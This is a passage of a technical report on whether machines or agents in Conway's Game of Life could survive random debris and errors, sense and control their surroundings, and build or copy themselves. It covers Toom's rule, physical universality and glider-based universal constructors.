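The independence assumption is false, because live cells in ash come in clumps, and clumping leaves more empty space between them. A better estimate treats whole objects as independent. Suppose an average object has five live cells and is three cells wide. There is then one object for every 179 cells or so, and a blank square needs no object to overlap it. The two estimates are far apart for small squares, but neither gives a large machine any hope:

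| Width of the square, in cells | Chance it is blank, independent cells | Chance it is blank, independent objects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 45% |
| 20 | 1 in 85,000 | 7% |
| 100 | 10⁻¹²³ | 10⁻²⁵ |
| 262,144 (one 0E0P metacell) | about 1 in 10 to the power of 847 million | about 1 in 10 to the power of 167 million |

An infinite random grid contains blank square regions of every size, but a machine may not be next to one. If it isn't, it would have to clear the surrounding cells itself or stay within the area it started with.

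### Borders, eaters and layered walls

A computer that stays put has an easier task than one that grows. Settled ash doesn't disturb anything around it, so a compact machine with a fixed memory mainly has to survive the gliders that its surroundings emit while they settle. On an infinite grid, that threat never quite ends. Nick Gotts, who studies very sparse random Life, points out in the forum thread *Unproven conjectures* that any arrangement gliders can build will still turn up somewhere after any number of generations. But stray gliders may become rare enough that a good border would last a very long time.

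The simplest proposal comes from Oscar Cunningham, who suggested in a comment on Flint's essay that the machine be surrounded by a border a million cells thick, filled with randomly placed blocks at a density of 0.1%. A glider would probably hit a block within a few thousand cells, so the chance of one getting across untouched is negligible. But collisions can release new gliders. If they release fewer than one each on average, a disturbance should die out before it gets far, but if they release more, one stray glider could start a chain reaction that reaches the machine. Cunningham thought the border would work but reported no test of it.

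Eaters are the only one of these defences that people have built and used widely, but each protects only a narrow path. LifeWiki's *Problem* lists as unsolved the question of whether any bounded pattern can absorb a glider from every direction and at every offset without lasting harm. This is a modest requirement, since the pattern faces only one glider and has unlimited time to recover.

According to LifeWiki's *Glider destruction*, one well-aimed glider can cleanly remove any still object of up to 11 live cells, except for four that need two gliders. In 2025 and early 2026, a forum member called PK22 found by computer that two gliders are enough for every still object of up to 23 cells, and for every still object known to occur naturally in ash. An 80-cell object seemed able to withstand two gliders until another member found a pair that destroyed it. These attacks require careful aim,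 so they don't show how long the objects would last against random hits.

Another commenter on Flint's essay, Gurkenglas, proposed stacking 10,000 copies of a wall in case some of them failed. If the layers failed independently and each stopped nine gliders out of ten, ten layers would let through only one glider in ten billion. But a collision that breaks one layer may throw debris at the next, so their failures may not be independent. The proposal also requires a wall to copy, which nobody has.

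The remaining option is repair. Dave Greene, in a 2009 reply to Shintyakov, imagined a machine that works behind a screen of blocks and goes back to repair the screen when a reaction goes wrong. He called the design hand-waving, and its central reaction was hypothetical. Such a machine would have to find the damage, build replacement parts among debris, and protect the machinery that does the repairs.

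### Can any wall be unbreachable?

Conway asked in 1972 whether some bounded pattern could keep its central cell from ever changing, whatever lay outside. LifeWiki calls this the Immovable Object Problem and lists it as open. In December 2025 a forum member conjectured that nothing in Life recovers from every impact. Another member replied that an attacker could always strike again while the object was recovering, which is a good reason to believe the conjecture but not a proof.

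The outer surface of a wall in Life can't be immovable. Take any live cell in the top row of a pattern. The three cells above it belong to the surroundings, and anywhere from zero to three of them may be live. If k of its other neighbours are live, its total can be k, k + 1, k + 2 or k + 3. A live cell survives only with two or three live neighbours, so at least two of these four totals kill it. An unbreachable wall would therefore have to allow damage at its surface and stop it further in.

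Even similar rules can differ in whether they allow a simple permanent shield. In B2/S2345, a relative of Life, a dead cell comes alive with two live neighbours and a live cell survives with two to five. A live cell with two live neighbours inside a pattern and three neighbours outside it therefore survives the next step whatever the state of those three. *Computation with competing patterns in Life-like automaton* (2011) presents a still pattern in this rule, six cells across, that no outside disturbance can destroy. Boxes made of such patterns can contain an explosion that would otherwise grow without limit, or keep one out.

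An agent in Life only needs a wall that holds in most of the surroundings the agent is likely to meet, whereas an immovable object would have to hold in all of them. A proof that immovable objects are impossible therefore wouldn't rule out a good enough wall. A sealed wall would also keep signals from getting in or out, so an agent behind it could compute safely but do nothing else.

### Life with random errors

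Vidunas and Vaicekauskas added errors to the rule itself by letting any cell flip spontaneously, but so rarely that a pattern settles before the next flip. They looked for an "immortal" pattern or group of patterns, one that flips can never turn into an empty grid or an explosion. On small grids with wrapped edges, from 5 × 5 to 10 × 10, they followed everything that repeated flips could make from a block and found none. The machines in Life are far too large for a search like this.

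Size makes the problem worse. At an error rate of one per trillion cell updates, there is a 36% chance of at least one error within the area of Rendell's first Turing machine before it finishes doubling a row of two ones. Many errors would be harmless, since a lone live cell in empty space dies at once, but a longer calculation gives more chances for a harmful one.

In *Thermodynamics in Stochastic Conway Game of Life* (2023), raising the chance of a spontaneous flip from zero to 2% shortens a population's average life. At higher rates the trend reverses, and above 18% the population practically never dies out, because random births keep adding live cells. A circuit could not survive at that error rate.

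Timing errors also matter. Fatès and Morvan, in *Perturbing the Topology of the Game of Life Increases its Robustness*, found that Life's overall behaviour is sensitive to whether all cells update together. A glider circuit depends on simultaneous updates even more directly, because a glider is a sequence of shapes that appear only if its cells update together.

### Toom's rule

Mathematicians have proved that some other cellular automata can withstand constant random errors. The best-known example, by Andrei Toom, stores a single bit. Each cell is 0 or 1, and at every step it takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. To store a 0, all the cells start at 0. Errors then create islands of 1s, which the rule has to remove faster than new ones build up.

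Here is how it removes a triangular island, with north at the top:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3

# . .      . . .      . . .      . . .
# # .      # . .      . . .      . . .
# # #      # # .      # . .      . . .
```

Every cell on the sloping edge has a 0 to its north and a 0 to its east, so the majority is 0 and the cell becomes a 0. No cell outside the triangle becomes a 1, because a 0 can change only if its northern and eastern neighbours are both 1s. Any finite island fits inside some triangle of this shape, so every finite island disappears, and one twice as wide takes about twice as long.

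The lopsided choice of neighbours is essential. Gács (2023), in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, compares Toom's rule with a vote among a cell and all four of its nearest neighbours. A square island doesn't shrink under that vote, because even a corner cell and the two neighbours that match it make up three of the five votes. If errors produce 1s more often than 0s, a large island of 1s grows. Toom's rule still removes such islands, because it shrinks them at a constant speed that a small rate of error can slow but not stop. Simulations suggest that it tolerates an error rate of about 6%.

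On an infinite grid, each cell is then probably correct at every later time, so the bit is never lost. A finite grid eventually loses the bit, but Gács notes that the time this takes grows exponentially with the grid's size.

### Computing with constant errors

Peter Gács and John Reif turned this memory into a computer in 1988. They started with a one-dimensional automaton that can run any program, and built a three-dimensional one that stores copies of each symbol across a whole plane of cells. At each step, Toom's rule first corrects errors within each plane. The original rule then acts along the lines that cross the planes, so that every copy of the computer takes its next step. The planes can be small for a calculation of limited length, because the number of copies of each symbol grows only as the square of the logarithm of S × T, where S is the number of cells the calculation uses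 and T is the number of steps.

This method fails in one dimension, where an island of errors is a stretch of cells with two ends. A majority vote can't push the ends together, so they wander at random. Many researchers suspected that every one-dimensional automaton with errors of all kinds must eventually lose all information about its initial state. Gács disproved this with an automaton that simulates a similar but more reliable automaton, which simulates another, and so on without end. Each level deals with larger groups of errors than the one below. Each cell has a very large number of states, and the proofs are long. In *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, he explains that ordinary error correction isn't enough, because a large group of errors can destroy the structure that does the correcting, so that structure must be able to rebuild itself.

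More recent work finds robust rules by training or search instead of proof. In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025), a rule trained to draw a pattern kept the pattern intact when some cells failed permanently, and restored it after temporary damage, although nobody had designed the rule to do either. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* (2025) describes a search for moving patterns that withstand disturbances in automata related to Lenia, a continuous extension of Life. In all this work the researchers choose the rule, whereas a builder in Life has to accept Life's rule and can choose only the pattern.

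### Why these proofs don't cover Life

Toom's general theorem covers two-state rules that erase every finite island and are monotonic, meaning that adding 1s now can never remove a 1 later. Life meets neither condition. A block on a blank grid is a finite island that never disappears, and a fourth live neighbour kills a cell that three would keep alive.

Failing these conditions doesn't prove that Life is unreliable, since Gács's one-dimensional automata aren't monotonic either, and they are reliable. But a rule that isn't monotonic can erase islands and still be unreliable. In 1978 Gács helped devise a simple one-dimensional rule that removes every island, whether of 0s or of 1s, yet it fails when errors are strongly biased. There is also no general test to apply to Life with errors, because Georgii Kurdyumov proved that no algorithm can decide, for every automaton with random errors, whether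 it eventually loses all information about its starting state.

Simulation seems to offer only a partial way round this. Goucher's p1 megacell can follow Toom's rule, so a grid of megacells could store a bit and use majority voting to correct any megacell that was in the wrong state. But a stray glider might destroy one of the eaters that store a megacell's rule, and that megacell would then follow a different rule from its neighbours. The voting could correct its state for a while, but nothing in Toom's rule would make the neighbours rebuild the eater.

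## Could an agent in Life sense and change what lies around it?

A machine that survived among ash would still have to find out what was there. In the real world, light reflects off a rock in every direction, so an eye can examine the rock from a distance without changing it. Life has no equivalent, because a block gives off nothing and doesn't affect another live cell until that cell comes within two cells of it. To check for a block 5,000 cells away, an agent has to send something to touch it, such as a glider or a spaceship with a spark (a few short-lived live cells) at its edge. The contact usually alters or destroys the block.

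### Learning by collision

Empty space is the easiest thing to detect. If a glider flies along a path and reaches a receiver at the far end, the path was clear and the test left it unchanged. If no glider arrives, something was in the way, but the collision has probably changed that object. The receiver must already be in place, because a glider comes back only if it hits something that happens to return it.

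Detectors inside machines avoid these difficulties because the designer knows which objects each one might encounter. The OTCA metapixel, for example, can test for eaters and ponds every tick because the eaters recover and each collision with a pond leaves the beehive needed for the next count.

A machine could read the distant noughts-and-crosses board, with its blocks for noughts and beehives for crosses, in much the same way. Suppose the nine plots are far apart, with clear paths between them, and each kind of object has its own fixed place within a plot. Then one glider per plot can test for the block and another for the beehive, so reading the whole board takes 18 gliders. Any method requires at least 15 yes-or-no answers, because there are 19,683 ways to fill the plots and 14 answers can distinguish only 16,384.

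A well-aimed glider can remove a block or a beehive without leaving debris, so every plot is empty after the test. A circuit then computes the next board, and further gliders collide to build it. None of this requires a new kind of part. The process is slow because a glider takes 20,000 generations to travel 5,000 cells diagonally, and a returning signal takes just as long.

The scheme fails if one plot contains a loaf. The glider hits it and doesn't arrive, so the machine records a nought or a cross, then tries to build the next board on top of whatever the collision left. Oscar Cunningham warned in the comments on Flint's essay that a sensor that hits something unexpected creates more debris to clear up. Gurkenglas had suggested waiting for a region to settle, so that only a few kinds of object remained, and then using sensors to tell them apart. That would leave fewer kinds to distinguish,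 but the agent would also need to know where each object was. A glider that hits a block one cell further to the side can produce a completely different result, and a blinker reacts differently depending on which way it points.

### Complete control over a region

The board reader handles 19,683 arrangements that its designer listed in advance. A much stricter test would be to handle all 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements of a ten-by-ten square of cells. *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?* (Janzing, 2010) made this test precise. It defined a cellular automaton as physically universal if someone can carry out any transformation of a finite region by choosing only what lies outside it.

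Formally, for every finite region R and every function h that assigns a new arrangement of R to each old one, there must be some surroundings e and some number of steps t such that

Fᵗ(c + e) on R = h(c), for every arrangement c of R

The symbols mean the following:

- F is one step of the automaton, and Fᵗ is t steps.
- c + e is the whole grid, with c inside R and e everywhere else.
- "On R" means that only the cells inside R have to come out right.

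The builder chooses the surroundings knowing R and h but not c. For example, if h swaps live and dead cells in a 1,000-by-1,000 square, the same machine has to work for all 2^1,000,000 possible patterns in that square. Measurement is a special case, in which R includes a spare patch of cells and h changes that patch according to what is in the rest of R.

Janzing's own definition covers only functions that give every arrangement a different result, but he noted that other functions can be obtained by applying these to larger regions. He also assumed that the automaton is reversible, so every grid has exactly one predecessor.

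He defined two weaker kinds of control as well:

- **Conditional state preparation:** for every starting arrangement c and every target d, some surroundings turn c into d. The builder can look at c first.
- **Unconditional state preparation:** for every target d, there are surroundings that turn every starting arrangement into d.

Even unconditional preparation is a weak requirement, since the shift automaton meets it. To fill a region with a particular pattern, the builder puts the pattern upstream and waits for it to slide into place. But the shift can't set a cell to 0 if it held a 1 and to 1 if it held a 0, because the old contents slide away without affecting what replaces them.

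### The cell that leaves no trace

Life is not physically universal, and a five-by-five block of cells is enough to prove it. Compare a block in which only the central cell is live with one in which every cell is dead:

```
one live cell      all dead           either, one generation later

. . . . .          . . . . .          ? ? ? ? ?
. . . . .          . . . . .          ? . . . ?
. . # . .          . . . . .          ? . . . ?
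. . . . .          . . . . .          ? . . . ?
. . . . .          . . . . .          ? ? ? ? ?
```

The live cell has no live neighbours, so it dies. Each of the eight cells around it has one live neighbour, so none of them comes alive. The question marks are cells whose next state depends on what lies outside the block. Neither they nor any cells further away touch the centre, so their next states are the same in both cases. From generation 1 onwards the two grids are identical, whatever the surroundings are.

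Let h be the function that swaps these two arrangements and leaves all others unchanged. A machine that carries out h must produce different results from the two arrangements, but no machine can, because both starting grids have the same future.

A three-by-three block would not be enough for this proof, because a dead cell at its edge might have two live neighbours outside the block. The live centre would then be its third live neighbour and cause a birth. The five-by-five block has a dead border wide enough that no cell neighbours both the centre and a cell outside the block.

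Life also lacks the weaker kinds of control. In a comment on Aaronson's blog post *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, D. Eppstein pointed to the Garden of Eden theorem. If an automaton loses information, because it has two finite patterns that can be swapped without affecting the future, then it also has a finite pattern that can never arise, because it has no predecessor. Such a pattern is called a Garden of Eden.

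The proof is a matter of counting. Take a square 5k cells across and divide it into k² blocks of five by five. Each block has 2²⁵ arrangements, but two of them always lead to the same result, so the square can produce at most

(2²⁵ − 1)^(k²)

different patterns one generation later. Those patterns occupy the inner square, which is 5k − 2 cells across and has 2^((5k − 2)²) arrangements. When k reaches about 465 million, the inner square has more arrangements than the outer one can produce, so some of them have no predecessor. Much smaller Gardens of Eden are known, but this argument needs nothing except one vanishing cell.

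Life fails Janzing's weakest test because some patterns, called Gardens of Eden, cannot arise from any earlier state. No surroundings can turn a blank region into one, even if the builder knows that the region is blank.

### Four clouds of particles

Reversibility prevents information from disappearing, but it isn't enough for physical universality. Norman Margolus's billiard-ball automaton is reversible and can compute with colliding particles, yet it allows impenetrable walls. If these walls form a sealed box, no machine outside can find out whether a particle is bouncing around inside it.

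Janzing left open whether any automaton was physically universal. Schaeffer (2014), in *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, built one by modifying Margolus's rule. Particles move diagonally, and their number never changes. The rule divides the grid into two-by-two squares and shifts the division at every step. If two particles meet head-on in a square that also holds a third, the third turns back. In every other case, the particles keep moving in the same direction.

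This rule allows no walls, and any finite group of particles eventually falls apart into four clouds that move away from one another forever. Janzing and Wocjan (2018), in *Does universal controllability of physical systems prohibit thermodynamic cycles?*, state the exact limit. If everything outside a square s cells wide starts out empty, the square is empty at step s and at every step after that. (They count each two-by-two square as one cell and two of Schaeffer's steps as one.)

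Because the automaton is reversible, the clouds still contain everything there was to know about the square. Schaeffer's machine exploits this as follows:

1. It waits for the contents of the square to disperse.
2. Particles that the builder has placed outside the square intercept the four clouds.
3. Further collisions turn the clouds into a row of bits from which a circuit can recover the original arrangement.
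4. The circuit computes h.
5. The machine turns the answer into new clouds, which converge on the square and form the required arrangement.

Everything breaks apart by itself, so the machine only has to catch the pieces and never has to examine an intact object. Schaeffer also built a working example in Golly.

The finished arrangement usually lasts only one step before the particles move on, so an outside observer has to know when to look. The builder can signal the moment by adding a particle that reaches a particular cell at that step. The machine then disperses too. Aaronson, whose research group Schaeffer belonged to, pointed out that a second layer of machinery could catch its remains and rebuild it, and that a third layer could do the same for the second.

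Schaeffer's automaton is circuit universal, but it has no equivalent of Rendell's machine with the growing tape, because any finite group of particles is flying apart after a limited time and can compute nothing more. Its complete control over regions therefore doesn't imply the ability to compute without limit from a finite pattern. The converse fails too, because Life can carry on any computation from a finite pattern but lacks complete control over its regions.

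### The same result on a line

Salo and Törmä, in *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, found an automaton of this kind on a single row of cells. Its particles move left or right at one or two cells per step, which makes four kinds. A cell can contain at most one particle of each kind, so it has 2⁴ = 16 possible states. When two particles of the same speed meet in a cell, any particle of the other speed there reverses direction.

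To see why everything disperses in this automaton, suppose all the particles start in cells 0 to 9. After t steps, every particle moving right is in cell t or beyond, and every particle moving left is in cell 9 − t or further left. Reversals don't change this, because they happen only in cells that contain particles moving both ways, and such cells lie within both limits. After five steps, the particles moving right are all in cell 5 or beyond and those moving left are all in cell 4 or further left, so the two groups can never meet again.

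The same collisions can act as logic gates. Suppose a fast particle moving right enters a cell. A slow particle moving right arrives at the same moment if A is 1, and a fast particle moving left does if B is 1. The slow particle turns back only if the left-moving one is there too, so a slow particle leaves to the left exactly when A and B are both 1, which gives an AND gate. If the slow particle is always there, it continues to the right exactly when B is 0, which gives a NOT gate. These two gates are enough to build any circuit.

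Salo and Törmä also constructed an automaton in which the machine's final state doesn't depend on the contents of the region it worked on. In the ordinary version, the remains of the machine can retain information about the old contents. Salo and Törmä left open whether a physically universal automaton can have only two states, as Life does.

Later work extended physical universality beyond ordinary cellular automata. Schaeffer (2015), in *A Physically Universal Quantum Cellular Automaton*, gave a quantum version. Salo and Törmä (2020), in *A Physically Universal Turing Machine*, used a single head with only five internal states that moves over a two-dimensional grid of 0s and 1s. They had to adapt Janzing's definition so that the head starts inside the region, since nothing happens in a region the head never visits.

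Schaeffer's physically universal automaton and its one-dimensional counterpart are both reversible, so neither can simulate an irreversible automaton such as Life, and neither is intrinsically universal.

### Complete control leaves nothing safe

An agent in a physically universal world could, with the right preparation, take apart anything it met. But the agent is also a finite region, so some arrangement of its surroundings would take the agent apart. Salo and Törmä similarly point out that for every machine that dismantles patterns, there has to be a larger one that can dismantle it.

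Janzing proved that no finite machine in a physically universal world can put a region into a given state and keep it there forever regardless of its surroundings. The machine and the region together form a larger finite region, and physical universality guarantees that some arrangement of the surroundings will swap the contents of this larger region with those of a distant one. The protected state is then lost unless the distant region happened to contain a copy.

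Janzing and Wocjan showed that in Schaeffer's automaton, a machine that protects a single cell by returning it to its original state n times needs at least n/4 − 1 prepared cells. Doing this a million times takes at least 249,999 prepared cells. The machine must also be at least as many cells across as the number of steps it has to last, because otherwise everything it was made of would have left the area by then.

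They contrast this with a modified version of Life that has a third state called a brick. A brick never changes, and its neighbours treat it as a dead cell. A blinker inside a ring of bricks keeps flipping forever, whatever happens outside. In Life itself, they note, a blinker in unknown surroundings may not keep flipping. A ring of bricks is impossible in a physically universal automaton, because nothing outside the ring can affect what is inside.

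This makes physical universality a strange goal when designing a world for agents. An agent has to affect its surroundings while resisting some of their effects on it. The best world for agents might allow less than complete control, with some structures that are hard to destroy but still let signals through.

### Aaronson's eggheads

Aaronson valued Janzing's question because so many rules can run any program that we learn little about what else is possible under a rule from knowing that it can. Some of these rules might produce what he called a universe of "ivory-tower, eggheaded nerds". Its inhabitants could search for counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes), but they couldn't shelter from a hail of live cells, or even tell whether one was falling.

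Aaronson is right that Turing universality doesn't guarantee that an agent can sense or change its surroundings. Even a perfect noughts-and-crosses player may be unable to read a board that isn't on its tape. It is harder to say whether agents in Life actually are limited to computing, and Life's failure to be physically universal is weak evidence that they are.

No agent can detect the lone cell in the five-by-five block after the first generation, but only because the cell no longer affects anything, so an agent loses nothing by missing it. An agent also doesn't need to be able to build a Garden of Eden. Aaronson remarked that no ordinary computer is physically universal, since a physically universal device in our universe would have to be able to rearrange matter in every way the laws of physics allow. People manage with much coarser control, and can move a chair without choosing the position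 of every atom in it.

A reader called Liron suggested grading automata by how coarse the controllable patterns have to be. Schaeffer replied that Life probably has some way to store a number of bits proportional to a square's area inside it, so that a machine outside could apply any transformation to them. The noughts-and-crosses board is a small example, since the machine that reads it could carry out any function from boards to boards. So the case against complete control in Life doesn't apply to coarse control. No one has yet proved that an agent can have coarse control over objects it finds, rather than objects laid out for it on nine known plots.

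Physical universality wouldn't prove that either, because its definition lets the builder arrange everything outside the region. An agent's designer chooses one finite pattern and controls nothing outside it. If influence travels at most one cell per step, as in Life, a job that takes t steps depends only on cells within t of the region, and those further away can be in any state. That narrows the difference slightly, but the builder still has to prepare everything nearby that matters, including the empty space.

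Janzing and Wocjan count this preparation as a resource the machine needs. They distinguish a machine with finitely many live cells on a blank grid from a machine that works when all but finitely many cells are unknown. A blank cell counts as prepared if the machine depends on its being blank, so a computer that needs an endless blank grid needs infinitely many prepared cells, even if only a few hundred thousand of them are live. This is a fairer measure of what an agent needs, and it applies equally well to Life. But physical universality, unlike Turing universality, requires a machine that works on a region whose contents the builder doesn't know.

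Schaeffer's machine would also fail in Aaronson's hailstorm. When a reader asked about noise, Aaronson called the construction "wildly sensitive to the tiniest amount of noise". One stray particle can turn another back, which spoils the decoding. Schaeffer thought someone might eventually find a physically universal automaton that tolerates faults, as people had for ordinary computation, but he added that no machine could correct an error that struck the region before the machine had examined it. In a reversible automaton, a different, undamaged arrangement would have evolved into the same state, so nothing marks that state as damaged. Schaeffer's result shows that a rule can allow complete sensing and control, but an agent would still need protection from noise while using them.

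Reversibility also limits what an agent can do to its surroundings. Two different grids in a reversible automaton never become the same grid, so an agent can't turn every mess into the same tidy arrangement without moving the differences somewhere else. Paul Christiano, commenting on Flint's essay, concluded that controlling a large region under reversible physics is impossible on average and can succeed only with some assumption about the environment, such as that it is sparse. Life has no such restriction, because its rule can turn many different arrangements into the same blank space. Alex Altair took this as a good reason to think that a machine for clearing ash is possible. The lone cell that vanishes without trace rules out complete control, but it also shows that some debris disappears without the agent having to clear it.

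## Could an agent in Life build, copy itself and clear space in debris?

An agent that clears a region still has to put something there, so it must be able to construct as well as compute. Constructing means building a new object in space the machine didn't occupy before. A computation only leaves symbols where the machine already stores them, as when Rendell's Turing machine finishes with gliders in its stack cells. The difference is easy to miss because a program called a quine can print its own complete source code, but printing a machine's description doesn't build a working machine.

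John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s how a machine could copy itself. His machine, a universal constructor, can build any pattern in a broad class from a coded description. To copy itself, it follows its own description to build a second machine, then copies the description and gives the copy to that machine. The design needs cells with 29 possible states, and estimates of its size range from 50,000 to 200,000 cells.

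### Computing without copying

Von Neumann's constructor can also run any program, so it is natural to guess that an automaton that can run any program can support machines that copy themselves. Cotler and colleagues proved that this is false. They distinguish two kinds of universality:

- **Local universality:** the automaton can run a universal Turing machine in a bounded region that grows only as the machine uses more tape.
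- **Global universality:** the automaton is intrinsically universal, in a version of the definition that also covers automata of lower dimension.

They also needed a test for self-replication that excludes trivial spreading, such as dye diffusing through water. At minimum, they require a bounded pattern that goes through at least two steps of activity and gives rise to arbitrarily many copies, each of which goes through the same activity.

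Their counterexample is a row of cells that serves as a tape, with Turing machine heads moving along it. A single head can run any program. Whenever two heads come close to each other, both halt. To stop heads from leaving each other messages on the tape, every head marks each cell it leaves with an arrow in the direction it is going:

```
→ → → H ← ← ←   → → H ← ←
```

The arrows in a head's own territory therefore always point towards it. If the left-hand head (H) in the diagram keeps moving right, it passes over its own left-pointing arrows and eventually reaches a right-pointing one. That arrow belongs to the other head, so the left-hand head halts.

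The automaton is locally universal, but nothing in it can replicate. A head can copy any amount of tape, including a full description of itself. To copy the machine, though, it would have to make a new head or take over an existing one, and the rule allows neither.

A globally universal automaton can support replication because it can simulate von Neumann's automaton, including its replicator. According to Cotler and colleagues, every globally universal automaton supports universal self-replicators (machines that copy themselves and can also run any program), and every automaton that supports these is locally universal. The reverse isn't true in either case. Some reversible automata, for instance, support universal self-replicators but aren't globally universal, because they can't simulate irreversible automata.

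Copying doesn't require computing either. Christopher Langton's loops, which occupy 86 cells in an eight-state automaton, copy themselves but can't run arbitrary programs.

Life has both kinds of universality, so it supports self-replication. The 0E0P metacell allows this even on a blank grid. Cotler and colleagues say the theory still has to incorporate environmental noise, and for a replicator in Life, ash is a large part of that problem.

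### Fifteen gliders that can build anything gliders can build

*Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* describes a method that people who build Life patterns completed in November 2022. For any pattern that colliding gliders can build, there is a way to place 15 gliders on a blank grid so that they eventually produce that pattern and leave nothing else behind.

Fifteen gliders contain only 75 live cells, but there is no upper limit on the size of the patterns they can build. The distances between the gliders must encode the pattern, because nothing else about the gliders can vary without limit.

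The idea came from a hoax in 2015, when a forum member claimed to have intercepted a secret signal about a giant spaceship that 386 gliders could build. Adam P. Goucher dismissed the story but thought the number was plausible, because if 385 gliders could build a universal constructor, the distance to one more glider could encode the entire blueprint.

A machine can read a distance by bouncing a glider off something that is approaching. Suppose an object D cells away travels diagonally towards the machine at 1/12 of a cell per generation. The machine sends out a glider, which travels at 1/4 of a cell per generation:

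1. The gap closes at 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3 of a cell per generation, so they meet after 3D generations. The object has moved D/4 cells and is now 3D/4 away.
2. The reply, another glider, needs 3D generations to cover that distance.
3. The object moves another D/4 cells in the meantime, so it is D/2 cells away when the reply arrives.

Each round trip halves the distance. If the machine also detects whether the distance was odd, and rounds down when it was, it reads the number one binary digit at a time. Starting from a distance of 13 units, it reads 1 and the distance falls to 6, then reads 0 and the distance falls to 3, then reads 1 and the distance falls to 1, and then reads a final 1. These digits are 13 in binary, lowest digit first.

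The approaching object is a switch engine, a moving pattern that leaves a trail of debris and sends a steady stream of gliders ahead of it. An incoming glider can meet the switch engine at two points in its cycle. Depending on the point, the collision either sends a glider back or removes one from the switch engine's own stream, leaving a gap that the machine detects.

The digits then act as commands. One combination pulls a block three steps closer along a diagonal, and another pushes it four steps away. Together they can move the block any whole number of steps, since a push and a pull leave it one step further away. Further commands duplicate the block or release gliders towards the building site.

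These gliders arrive one at a time, but most recipes for large objects need several to arrive together from different directions. The machine therefore first builds a "seed", a cluster of still objects that release gliders when a signal reaches them. A single glider can then set off the synchronized collision. *Miscellaneous topics in Conway's Game of Life* traces this slow style of building back to a replicator blueprint by Richard Schroeppel, in which all the gliders travelled on diagonals of one colour, like a bishop in chess.

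The first version, by Goucher and Dave Greene, needed 329 gliders. Replacing its stationary circuits with streams from switch engines cut this to 59, and further changes reduced it to 32. In September 2020 Daniel Vargas reduced it to 17, using four switch engines made from four gliders each, plus one glider for the first target. A forum member called dani found a way to make two of the engines from seven gliders instead of eight, and then she and Pavel Grankovskiy found a way to make the target with fewer gliders.

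The machine also has to remove its own debris, which can stretch for an astronomical distance. It builds corderships, which are spaceships made of several switch engines, to delete the debris as they fly along it. At the far end it builds absorbers that destroy the corderships. A fixed amount of work can clear a trail of any length because the machine's designers know exactly what is in the trail.

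Nobody has run the complete process. The machine needs around 1.2 million digits to build its main construction arm, so the initial distance is on the order of 2^1,200,000 cells, a number with more than 361,000 decimal digits. In the demonstrations, the machine reads 28 digits from the distance and the rest from two streams of spaceships placed in the starting pattern. Grankovskiy used this method in November 2022 to show a 16-glider version building a decimal counter and cleaning up after itself.

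The result therefore shows that Life allows extremely general construction, but this method needs more blank space than any construction described so far. A single stray block on the path between the machine and the approaching engine could corrupt the digits, and the machine would then build something else or nothing.

### Some stable objects can't be built

The 15 gliders can build only what other gliders could build, which excludes some patterns. They can't build a Garden of Eden, for instance, because it has no predecessor. Some still objects can't be built either, even though they have a predecessor. *29-year-old Conway conjecture settled* reports that two researchers at the University of Turku found a finite example. If it is present in one generation, it must have been there in the generation before.

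Because the arrangement can exist in one generation only if it existed in the generation before, it must have been there from the start. No machine can build one and no collision can produce one, so an agent could have one only if someone had put it in the starting grid.

This limit matters little to a builder who can choose the parts. According to Feedbagel's *Research Shows All 23-Bit Still Life Patterns in Conway's Game of Life*, gliders can build every still object with 23 live cells, and the smallest known object they cannot build has 154. Every machine in this report built from gliders avoids the problem by using small, common parts.

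### A spaceship that starts as a single row

A recent example of self-construction is a spaceship that is one cell high in one of its phases. LifeWiki's *Unidimensional spaceship* credits Hippo.69 with completing it on 1 December 2025, after a collaboration that began in 2016. A second version, less than a quarter of the size, followed five weeks later.

The first ship starts as a row 3,707,300,605 cells long, according to LifeWiki's *One-cell-thick pattern*. Fewer than 1% of those cells are live. The ship moves two cells every 133,076,755,768 generations, according to the announcement quoted in *1D Conway's Life glider found, 3.7B cells long*. It can only move along its own row, because a one-row pattern is symmetrical above and below the row and the rule of Life preserves that symmetry.

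The row works like a fuse attached to a tape, both made of blinkers. A reaction burns through the fuse, and the spacing between its blinkers determines which spaceships come out. These spaceships build a tape reader, which follows the instructions on the long, sparse tape to build a universal constructor. The constructor then rebuilds the whole row two cells further along.

A row of blinkers would never do this by chance, so the ship shows how much a coded description can achieve in Life. By definition, a spaceship also leaves no debris. But each cycle begins and ends with one ship, so it moves without multiplying. It also has to keep billions of cells of instructions intact for 133 billion generations, so, like the 15-glider machine, it depends on a blank grid.

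### Flint's control question

Flint posed the problem of building in uncleared surroundings. In his version, the grid is 10³⁰ cells on each side, and you choose the state of every cell in a square in one corner, 10²⁰ cells on each side. All the other cells start in random states, and you have to design your square without seeing them. The goal is for the whole grid to look like a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ generations. The control question is whether any starting square can achieve this.

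The square covers only one part in 10²⁰ of the grid. The deadline leaves plenty of time for travel, since a glider could cross the grid diagonally in 4 × 10³⁰ generations. But the grid has 10⁶⁰ cells, so the deadline allows only one generation per cell. A single machine that cleared and rebuilt the grid place by place would not finish in time, so many machines must work at once. The square has room for 10³⁰ machines, each 100,000 cells across, or for a smaller number that copy themselves.

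The answer to the question as first stated is no. Richard Kennaway pointed out that the random region could contain a copy of your square in the opposite corner, rotated by 180 degrees, with nothing in between. The grid would then keep that rotational symmetry forever, and a smiley face doesn't have it. Flint therefore asks for success in at least 99% of random surroundings, although an appendix to his essay suggests a much weaker standard of 1%.

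He also asks for a grid close to the target, because an exact match may be impossible. Your square has 2^(10⁴⁰) possible arrangements and the whole grid has 2^(10⁶⁰), so for any given surroundings, your square can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible final grids. The target should also have a short description, as a smiley face does.

Flint thought one plausible solution was an AI that gathers information, forms hypotheses and acts on them. He developed this into the AI hypothesis, that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself does so through perception, thought and action that we would recognise as AI. To exclude things like exploding stars, which also affect large regions, Flint counts only patterns that could produce an arbitrary simple shape.

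### What happens when gliders hit ash

The answer to the control question depends on whether a builder can clear ash. Drawing the face on a blank grid would be a large but ordinary construction job, but in ash the builder would first have to clear a route to the site and then the site itself.

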